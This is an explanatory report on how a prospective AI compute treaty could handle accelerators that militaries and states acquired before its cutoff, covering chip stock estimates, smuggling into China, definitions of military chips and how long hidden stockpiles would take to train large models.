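# Military AI chips acquired before a compute treaty: exemption, declaration and verification

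## What is a compute treaty, and why do chips bought before it matter?

A compute treaty is an international agreement that limits or monitors the specialised chips used for advanced AI, or what their owners do with them. None exists yet, but researchers have drafted several, mostly because outsiders can count chips more easily than any other part of AI development. Chips are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and power, whereas algorithms and data can be copied and sent electronically.

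Millions of these chips already exist, and some may belong to armed forces or secret government projects. The drafters of any such treaty would have to decide whether it covers existing chips and, if so, how to find them.

### Accelerators and the units that measure them

The chips in question are accelerators, which are specialised for AI calculations. The best known are GPUs (graphics processing units), which Nvidia and others first designed for computer graphics, and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). An AI model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, developers run enormous amounts of text or other data through the model and adjust the weights a little after each batch. Nearly all of that work is multiplication and addition, and an accelerator carries out thousands of these operations at once, while an ordinary processor handles a few streams of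 instructions at a time.

Engineers count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A training run has a total in FLOP, and a chip has a speed in FLOP per second. A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes six FLOP per weight for each word-fragment of training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a six followed by 24 zeros.

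Training on that scale takes thousands of chips. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre accelerator from 2022, is rated at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in a number format common in training, and real training runs get perhaps 40 percent of that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. At that rate, one H100 would need more than 300 years to train it, and 4,000 joined by a fast network would need about a month.

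Data centres mix chips of different makes and ages, so analysts measure their combined computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip that does the same arithmetic 2.5 times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.5 H100e, and four older chips that each run at a quarter of the H100's speed together count as 1 H100e. The conversion is rough because it ignores memory and the connections between chips, which can matter as much as speed in a large training run.

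### What a treaty would restrict

Some proposals would cap the number of operations used in a training run. The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. A cap alone is hard to verify because a training run leaves no public trace of how many operations it used. Outsiders have to take the developer's word unless they know where the chips are and what they are doing.

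A registry would require owners to report which accelerators they hold and where they are, and to report again when chips change hands. FLOP per second is the more natural unit here because a registry covers capacity whether or not anyone is using it.

Monitoring data centres would let inspectors check how the chips are used. Inspectors would have access to the building, backed by tamper-proof cameras and by sensors on the power supply and network. They could also rerun a sample of the operator's declared work to see whether the results match. If doubts remained, they could require the operator to switch the chips off and then check that the chips stayed off. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, this monitoring would apply to any group of chips above 16 H100 equivalents (H100e), which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

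Most proposals combine these elements. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, compares eight proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors and four require an authority's approval before training begins, but only the draft by Scher and colleagues would gather chips into monitored facilities. The comparison covers only technical feasibility and leaves aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which may well be the larger obstacle for chips in military hands.

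### From signature to entry into force

A treaty becomes binding some time after governments announce it. Negotiators first agree on a text. States then sign it, which for most major treaties signals an intention to join. Ratification is the later, formal act by which a state consents to be bound, often after a vote at home; in the United States, two thirds of the senators present must approve. The treaty becomes binding when it enters into force, usually after enough signatories have ratified it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970, once the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and forty other states had ratified it.

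A compute treaty would also need a cutoff date to determine whether a chip counts as new or legacy. Negotiators could set it at the treaty's announcement, signature, entry into force or some other point. A state's legacy stockpile consists of the accelerators that it or its companies held before the rules began to apply, whether they are running or in storage.

Negotiators could deal with that stockpile through a grandfather clause, which exempts things acquired before a set date from some or all of the new rules. When a country makes seat belts compulsory in new cars, for example, it commonly lets people keep driving older cars without them. Lawmakers can accept this because old cars wear out, and because a missing belt mostly endangers the people inside the car. A compute treaty might give old chips a partial exemption, requiring states to declare them but not to submit them to inspection.

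### Stock and flow

Economists distinguish a flow, the amount added over a period, from a stock, the amount already there. The flow of new accelerators is easier to control than the stock of existing ones. Koopmanschap and Barten trace that flow to a handful of firms. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at those few sites could log each accelerator at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. If tracking failed, governments could in the worst case halt production.

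The existing stock of chips has no such bottleneck. Manufacturers have already sold about 20 million of them, by the count Koopmanschap and Barten use, and buyers have installed, resold or stored them in many countries. Most have no built-in way to report their location. Engineers are working on ways for a chip to prove its identity and status to a remote server, but Scher and colleagues consider the methods immature and point out that an owner could refuse to update the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it. Border checks help less with chips than with nuclear material, which passing detectors can identify by its radiation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that no comparable method works for AI chips.

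Suppose a treaty registers every accelerator that leaves a factory from 1 January 2028, and a state already has 100,000 H100e in a warehouse on that day. Those chips left the factory before the rule took effect, so they never have to be registered.

Scher and colleagues argue that the risk from unmonitored chips depends on their absolute number as well as their share of the total. Chips bought before the treaty therefore still matter, even if production grows so fast that new chips soon far outnumber them. If the world's registered capacity grows tenfold, the warehouse becomes a much smaller fraction of it but still holds 100,000 H100e, 25 times what the DeepSeek-R1 calculation above required.

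The strength of the objection depends on the treaty's purpose. Governments that mainly want to preserve a balance of power may not worry much about a hoard equal to one percent of the declared total. If the purpose is to stop anyone from training a model above a fixed size, a single large enough hoard defeats the treaty, however many other chips inspectors monitor. The seat-belt comparison also fails in this case, because the danger from an exempt chip does not fall mainly on its owner.

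Koopmanschap and Barten observe that if the tracking of new chips works, the search for hidden capacity is necessary only when the agreement begins, because no more chips can escape tracking afterwards. They expect most existing capacity to be reported in a baseline declaration, the first inventory that each state submits, so the search would concentrate on whatever the declarations left out. Any chip missing from that inventory would stay uncounted until somebody found it or it broke. Scher and colleagues expect Washington and Beijing each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so trust will not make up for gaps in the declarations. Even so, two of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison list no measure for finding undeclared capacity.

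### The military part of the stock

"Military stockpile" is partly a hypothetical category. Governments publish little about the AI chips their armed forces own, so the term covers both publicly recorded purchases and hoards that a state might have, or might build once it expects a treaty. Scher and colleagues judged in passing in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist, and warned that this could change as governments recognised what advanced AI might mean for their power. That judgement is now about a year old. Treaty drafters have to plan for secret stockpiles anyway, because a rival government is unlikely to disarm knowing only that they probably don't exist.

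### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No compute treaty exists, and what the United States and China have announced so far concerns other matters. After Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred term, while Beijing used "AI" in its list of outcomes, which appears in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set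 up AI safety channel*.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The US and China would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, neither of which involves counting chips.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a short news item that does not explain what the guardrails are. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This second agreement is more relevant to military chips, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*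 notes that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. Neither government has said publicly how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement also concerns who makes decisions, so a state could comply fully while owning any number of accelerators.

CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* noted that China's official account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention chips. The existing chip rules between the two countries are export controls, which Washington imposes unilaterally. It tightened them on 16 November, three days before the leaders met, to stop Chinese firms from renting advanced American chips in data centres abroad.

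*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks that the US government, exporters or accredited auditors could introduce within about a year to establish whether exported chips are still where they should be, who is using them and for what. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the same checks could help monitor future international agreements on AI. They would cover the part of the existing stock that is already subject to American export rules, but not the accelerators that China makes for itself or those that the US government keeps at home.

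Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sees little hope for now that Washington and Beijing will accept a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Trager, 2026), the Greek version of an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, proposes an international standard-setting body as the realistic short-term option. Trump and Xi may meet a fourth time this year, at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Meanwhile, chipmakers continue to sell accelerators, and each one sold before a treaty's cutoff date adds to the stock that the treaty would have to exempt or track down.

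## How many accelerators exist, and how many do militaries hold?

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with a combined capacity of about 20 million H100e. Seven American technology companies owned more than three quarters of it. Armed forces also own some chips, but neither the US nor the Chinese government publishes a total, and any estimate depends on what counts as a military chip. Estimates for the United States range from tens of thousands of H100e, counting only machines publicly linked to weapons work, to more than 15 million, counting every chip the government might call on in an emergency.

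### The world stock and its owners

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI. It uses chip designers' revenue and average prices to estimate how many chips of each model they have sold, then divides the chips among buyers using company statements, financial filings and analysts' estimates. To convert chips to H100e, it compares their rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that developers now commonly use.

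Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) ranks Google as the largest owner, with about 5 million H100e, almost 4 million of it in its own TPUs. Google is one of five American "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest data-centre networks. Epoch AI calculated that the five together owned 71 percent of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

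| Owner | Capacity at the end of 2025 (H100e) |
|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | about 9.3 million |
| CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs | about 850,000 |
| xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX | about 550,000 |
| Chinese companies, through official channels | about 1.1 million |
| Everyone else | about 3.4 million |

Koopmanschap and Barten draw on the same data. They give a world total of 20.2 million "chips", of which named companies own 15.7 million, China 1.12 million and other owners 3.36 million. The Chinese figure shows that they are counting in H100e rather than physical chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* lists China's purchases by model, and those of the models that Epoch AI tracks add up to about 3.2 million physical chips, equivalent to only 1.16 million H100e, which is close to the 1.12 million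 that Koopmanschap and Barten give.

The distinction matters to inspectors because they would count physical chips. Nearly half of those 3.2 million chips are H20s, which Nvidia slowed down to satisfy American export rules. An H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e, although this understates how well it runs trained models, because it has fast memory. By contrast, CoreWeave's newer fleet of about 520,000 GPUs counts as 850,000 H100e.

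These figures are also almost a year old, because Epoch AI's published ownership data end in the last quarter of 2025. The main chip designers sold about 4.5 million H100e in that quarter, nearly two thirds of it from Nvidia, according to Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world stock tripled in 2025 and will double or triple again in 2026. That would bring the total to roughly 40 to 60 million H100e by the end of this year.

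Not all of the chips sold are running. About 16 million of the 20 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The other 4 to 8 million were in transit, in storage or awaiting installation, so a warehouse full of idle accelerators doesn't by itself show that somebody is hiding them.

The total leaves out some chips that a treaty might cover. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), and its records begin in 2022 for Nvidia and later for the others. Smaller Chinese designers such as Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon would add roughly 200,000 H100e, by ChinaTalk's count. The total also omits Nvidia's unsold and undelivered hardware, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. It does include chips that owners have retired, but Epoch AI expects the effect to be small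 because most of the chips counted are new.

Epoch AI has no separate category for militaries. It says the 3.4 million H100e in the last row of the table belong to smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects outside the United States, businesses that buy their own chips, and research bodies such as the US national laboratories. Accelerators that a military bought for itself would mostly fall into this group. Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company, so those a military rents from Amazon would appear under Amazon. "China" in the table means Chinese companies, and Epoch AI does not estimate how much the Chinese government owns.

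### Chips smuggled into China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have met part of the demand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world stock and a third of the stock in China. It is also close to the 615,000 H100e that xAI was using at the time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

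Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total both from chips diverted and from chips bought.

The diversion estimate starts from a database of public allegations, which cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases, both unresolved, account for nine tenths of that capacity. American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers through a front company, though the indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth reached China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites.

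To account for unreported diversion, Epoch AI guesses that the known cases represent about 25 percent of the total, with a 90 percent range from 10 to 80 percent (a footnote gives 10 to 60). The 25 percent figure draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling. At that rate, the 282,000 H100e in the database would imply about 1.1 million in total. Epoch AI's median estimate of diversion is only about half that, 530,000 (90 percent interval 180,000 to 1.6 million), because it also discounts allegations that may be false or exaggerated and chips that may never have arrived.

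The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It allows for much larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the United States had banned the H20 and demand for smuggled chips rose. Some buyers arrange their own imports, so Epoch AI assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through these sellers and scales the result up to include the rest. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

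Epoch AI averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined interval starts at 290,000, higher than either estimate's lower bound, because averaging random draws from two distributions narrows the result. That narrowing is justified only if the two estimates' errors are largely independent. Some cases appear in both sets of evidence, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published interval.

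Two earlier estimates were lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated the number of chips smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, extended their work to 2025. Epoch AI compares the results as follows, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|
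| CNAS, then ChinaTalk: chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) |
| Epoch AI: chips | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) |
| CNAS, then ChinaTalk: H100e | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI: H100e | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

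The gap is wider in H100e than in chips because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers carried newer models. It puts the share of H100s and H200s in 2024 at about 83 percent, against 67 percent for CNAS, and assumes more of Nvidia's later Blackwell chips in 2025. (ChinaTalk's cumulative total is higher than its two years suggest because it counted the CNAS figure of 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e.)

The intervals overlap heavily, but this confirms less than it would if the estimates were independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI also took much of its resale model from CNAS. A single new case can also change the estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when the Supermicro indictment became public.

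Most of the smuggled chips are probably counted in the "everyone else" row of the ownership table, because Nvidia sold them to server assemblers and small cloud companies that then passed them on. They make up about a fifth of that row at Epoch AI's median estimate and would make up nearly half at its upper bound. Treaty inspectors who relied on sales records would look for these chips with the wrong owner in the wrong country. Epoch AI traces the chips only as far as the Chinese market, so its study does not show how many reached the armed forces.

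ChinaTalk estimates a much larger total for China, about 2.8 million H100e (range 1.8 to 4.8 million). That includes about 1 million H100e that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia. Under a treaty, the countries hosting those data centres would presumably have to declare the chips, even though Chinese companies use them.

A reader commenting on the ChinaTalk article cites an official Chinese speech that puts the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025 (one petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations). That would equal about 1.6 million H100s if measured in 16-bit arithmetic but 0.8 million if measured in 8-bit, and the reader does not say which format the speech used. A state could exploit the same ambiguity in a baseline declaration unless the treaty specified the format.

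### What counts as a military chip?

The simplest definition of military chips covers those that a defence ministry or an armed service owns. A broader one adds the chips they rent, usually from a cloud company whose other customers may be civilian. An even broader one includes every chip the state could requisition in a war. Chips inside weapons need separate treatment because they are usually a different kind of hardware.

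Even knowing who owns a chip does not always settle whether it is military. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, contains about 44,000 AMD accelerators, each roughly as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. It belongs to the Department of Energy, a civilian department, but its main job is to simulate nuclear weapons. A treaty that defined military chips as the Pentagon's property would not cover it. Intelligence agencies raise the same problem, since some of them are not part of a defence ministry.

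### What armed forces own

The Pentagon's existing stock of accelerators seems to be small and dispersed. Its fiscal 2027 budget papers describe a plan to move on from "scattered clusters" of GPUs, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The papers do not include the number of GPUs in those clusters.

In July 2026 the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, commissioned a machine built from Nvidia's GB300 chips. Naval Postgraduate School's *NPS Launches First NVIDIA DGX GB300 AI Supercomputer in U.S. Military* (2026) calls it the first of its type in the American armed forces. Nvidia sells the system as a rack of 72 GPUs, or roughly 180 H100e. One such rack would be well above the 16 H100e at which monitoring starts in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, though far smaller than El Capitan.

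The Pentagon wants far more, and has requested $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned GPUs and secure data centres. Epoch AI puts the price of a GPU in one of Nvidia's recent racks at just under $50,000, including networking, and each of these GPUs provides about 2.5 H100e of computing power. Spending the whole sum on these racks would buy around 590,000 GPUs, or 1.5 million H100e, which is more than Chinese companies had acquired through official channels by the end of 2025.

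The real number would probably be lower, because the money also has to pay for buildings, according to DefenseScoop. Accounts of the budget differ on what the money would cover. RIA Novosti, the Russian state news agency, read the same papers as requesting $46 billion in all: $29.5 billion for supercomputers and chips, $12.3 billion for data centres and $4.2 billion for supporting equipment such as cabling and encryption devices. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* describes a request of the same size, but as a programme for data centres and chips that the government would own outright.

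The AI Arsenal is also only a request so far, and it depends on a separate $350 billion package. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, describes that package in its *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* (2026). By July, leading Republicans on the congressional spending committees had "poured cold water" on it, wrote Lackey (2026) in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*. Lackey works for a company that sells AI software to the Pentagon and was arguing for a different use of the money, but the doubts came from the appropriators.

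American intelligence agencies were short of chips in spring 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a New York Times report in May that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request to buy advanced chips for them. According to The Next Web, which drew on the same reporting, the shortage on classified networks was so severe that the White House let the National Security Agency keep using an Anthropic model even though the Pentagon had blacklisted the company. Officials seeking money have a reason to stress scarcity, but agencies with a large secret stockpile would probably not have needed that exception. The episode is therefore modest evidence that the United States had no such stockpile in May 2026. At the price used above, $9 billion would buy at most about 450,000 H100e.

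The public record on China's armed forces is thinner and older. *Silicon Twist*, a 2022 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, searched Chinese military purchase records from 2020 and could identify only 97 individual AI chips, nearly all of American design. It found no orders for high-end chips from Huawei or other Chinese designers. The records show that the Chinese military was buying American accelerators through middlemen. But they leave out classified purchases and predate the export controls and most of Huawei's current range, so they are no basis for estimating how many chips the military holds today.

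### What they rent, and what stands on their land

Militaries also use chips owned by cloud companies. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, to bring advanced AI onto its classified networks (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). The announcement gave no chip numbers.

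Amazon and Microsoft already run separate groups of data centres, called regions, for secret and top-secret government work. They do not publish how many accelerators these contain, but Amazon announced in November 2025 that it would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing capacity to its government regions, with construction to begin in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that a modern AI data centre holds about 860 H100e per megawatt. At that density, Amazon's expansion would hold roughly 1.1 million H100e. Civilian agencies will use part of it, and nobody outside Amazon and the government knows how large the military share will be.

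A chip's location is no better as a test. XYZ's *Pentagon chce centrów danych dla AI. Kongres chce kontroli*, from a Polish news site, reports that the US Army has made conditional agreements for two commercial data centres on its land. The investment firm Carlyle is to build one at Fort Bliss in Texas by 2027, and CyrusOne, a data-centre company, is to build the other at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah by 2029. Private companies will own the data centres, and their customers may have nothing to do with defence, but inspectors would have to enter a military base to see the chips.

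In a letter on "strategic compute", OpenAI urges the American government to secure access now to the computing capacity it will need later, and compares the idea to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the country's emergency oil stock. This arrangement would fall between renting chips and requisitioning them. A government could pay companies for a guaranteed right to use their chips without owning any itself. An ownership test would exclude such a reserve from the military count.

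Public information about the Pentagon may be getting scarcer. Its AI office was renamed the Super Intelligence Office on Trump's orders and has redesigned its website, and experts are urging it to share as much with the public as its predecessor did (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

### What they could requisition, and what is in weapons

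Governments have legal powers to obtain the use of commercial chips in an emergency. American presidents have used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to order companies to put defence contracts ahead of other customers. China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian resources. Neither law was written for AI data centres, but a cloud company could hand over computing capacity much faster than a car factory could switch to making tanks.

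On this definition, the American count rises to about 15.7 million H100e, the combined holdings of the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI. Some of those chips are abroad, where the host government might object or want them for itself. Epoch AI does not track how many are abroad. China's count would be about 1.8 million H100e, the sum of official purchases and the median estimate of smuggled chips.

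Chips in weapons add very little computing capacity. Drones and missiles have little room or power to spare, so they use small processors rather than data-centre accelerators. One of Nvidia's more powerful modules for robots and drones, the Jetson AGX Orin, has about 7 percent of an H100's rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Ten thousand drones with one module each would carry about 700 H100e, and no fast network would connect them. Epoch AI's world total does not include such chips, and no public count covers those already in weapons.

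| Definition | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Owned by the armed forces or weapons laboratories | About 44,000 H100e in El Capitan, plus clusters with no published total | No usable figure; 97 chips identified in records from 2020 |
| Rented from cloud companies | No published figure; Amazon plans to add about 1.1 million H100e for all government customers | No published figure |
| Open to requisition | Up to about 15.7 million H100e | About 1.8 million H100e |
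| Built into weapons | No published figure; about 700 H100e per 10,000 drones | No published figure; the same conversion applies |

A treaty that treated military chips differently from civilian ones would have to choose one of these definitions, and states would adjust to its choice. Ownership is the easiest to check on paper, but a defence ministry could avoid an ownership test by having a contractor own the chips it uses. A test based on use would in principle be harder to avoid, but a cloud company can switch a chip from a retailer's work to the navy's in minutes. If a chip counted as military whenever the state could requisition it, an exemption for military chips would cover almost every accelerator in the country.

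## What could an untracked stockpile be used for, and for how long?

A state with undeclared accelerators could use them to train new AI models, or to modify or run existing ones. With 10,000 H100e, it could exceed the training limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty within three days, though a training run a thousand times larger than that limit would take about eight years. The chips gradually fail, but researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If that research continues at its recent pace, a hidden stockpile will become more dangerous over the next few years despite the failures.

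### Training time

The length of a training run depends on its size and on how much computing power the developer actually applies to it:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that a real run achieves. It is always below 100 percent because chips sometimes wait for data from memory or from each other. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 H100s at about 38 percent utilisation, according to TrendForce, close to the 40 percent assumed earlier. Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 396 trillion at 40 percent utilisation. Ten thousand H100s therefore carry out about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in just under three days.

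| Stockpile (H100e) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 290 days |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 6 days | 59 days |
| 660,000 | 1 hour | 4 days | 44 days |

The last row uses Epoch AI's median estimate of the capacity smuggled into China by the end of 2025. In the columns, 10²⁴ FLOP is the limit in the institute's draft. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that ten notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would be 20 times the size of the largest run at the start of 2025, as assumed in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation.

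Scher and colleagues publish a similar table in which every run finishes 2.5 times as fast, because they assume 50 percent utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the H100's rated speed. On their assumptions, 16 H100s (the most an owner could keep unmonitored under their draft) would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with five years on the assumptions used here.

All of these times assume that the chips form a single cluster with fast connections. During training, the chips must constantly exchange updates to the model's weights, and slow connections leave them idle. The last row of the table is the least realistic, because smuggled chips are spread among many buyers and putting 660,000 H100e in one place would take about 770 megawatts at the density of a modern AI data centre. The most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, needed about 300 megawatts,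 according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

Developers have also trained models on chips in separate places, but only small models. The largest successful attempt reached about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. If frontier runs now use between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, 0.1 percent would be 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP. A state with scattered chips could not keep up with the leading developers this way, but it could come close to the limit in the institute's draft. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into distributed training.

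### Running and modifying existing models

Running a trained model requires much less communication between chips than training one. Each copy can run on a few chips without exchanging data with the other copies, so a scattered stockpile loses little of its value for running models.

A stockpile of 10,000 H100e could run roughly 100,000 copies at once of a model that uses 100 billion weights for each word-fragment it writes, and a stockpile of 100,000 H100e could run a million. Running such a model takes about two operations per weight, a third as many as in training, or 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per fragment. Utilisation is usually lower than in training because the chip spends more of its time fetching weights from memory, so this estimate assumes 10 percent. Each H100 then produces about 500 fragments per second, enough for ten copies that each write 50 per second, much faster than a person types.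 If the model used a trillion weights per fragment, a tenth as many copies could run.

What that workforce could do depends on the model. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft mainly to prevent new training. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to contribute much to creating superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They warned that a treaty would also have to control the running of models once some were dangerous to run. Their judgement of existing models soon became outdated. In a discussion in July 2026, a member of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described AI companies as close to automating their own research. Running a million copies of a capable research model would be a serious covert project even if the owner never started a large training run.

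The owner could also start from an existing model. Developers routinely train finished models further, for example to make them better at programming, with far fewer operations than the original run. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty could stop people from using those models, so their draft sets a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that predate the agreement. Ten thousand H100e would reach that limit in seven hours.

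### The dilution argument

Some people think treaty drafters could largely ignore old chips because new production will soon dwarf them. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted in 2025 that the world stock would grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million H100e by December 2027. Growth has roughly matched that forecast, since Epoch AI's estimates imply 40 to 60 million H100e by the end of this year. A hidden stockpile of 500,000 H100e would be about 1 percent of the world's capacity now and half a percent a year later.

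The most detailed plan that relies on this argument is *AI 2040*, or Plan A, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The project presents it as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to put nearly all AI chips in data centres that each other's auditors can inspect. They then let AI advance at a controlled pace, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 while the world's computing capacity keeps growing.

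According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author helped write the scenario, the project estimates that governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. If China hid the remaining 1.5 percent and used it to train the most dangerous military AI it could, the project calculates that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. This is one reason Plan A is designed to finish within ten to twenty years instead of stopping AI indefinitely.

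One branch of the scenario follows such a covert project. At the start of 2029 the world has some 200 million H100e, about half of it used for AI research and development. The covert project has about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25 percent of the world total. A 1.5 percent share would be 3 million H100e, six times as much, so the 98.5 percent figure looks closer to a worst case than to what happens in this branch.

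A delay of more than a decade looks odd given the training-time table, which shows that 500,000 H100e could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in two months. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion, a reader raised a related objection, asking why the covert project should take until the 2040s when it has only about a year's work left. In the scenario, an unrestrained race would produce superintelligence in 2031, and the pause is fully in place by early 2030. The covert project can also read everyone else's research, because Plan A requires companies to publish it.

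A member of the project replied that computing power is a key driver of progress and that the covert project has far too little of it. Developing a new generation of models takes many experiments as well as the final training run. The open world has about 100 million H100e for this, 200 times what the covert project has. If progress were proportional to computing power, the covert project would need two centuries to match one year of the open world's progress. The scenario's estimate must therefore allow for a lot of help from published research, diminishing returns to extra chips, or both. The estimate is very sensitive to those allowances, and nobody has much evidence about how to set them.

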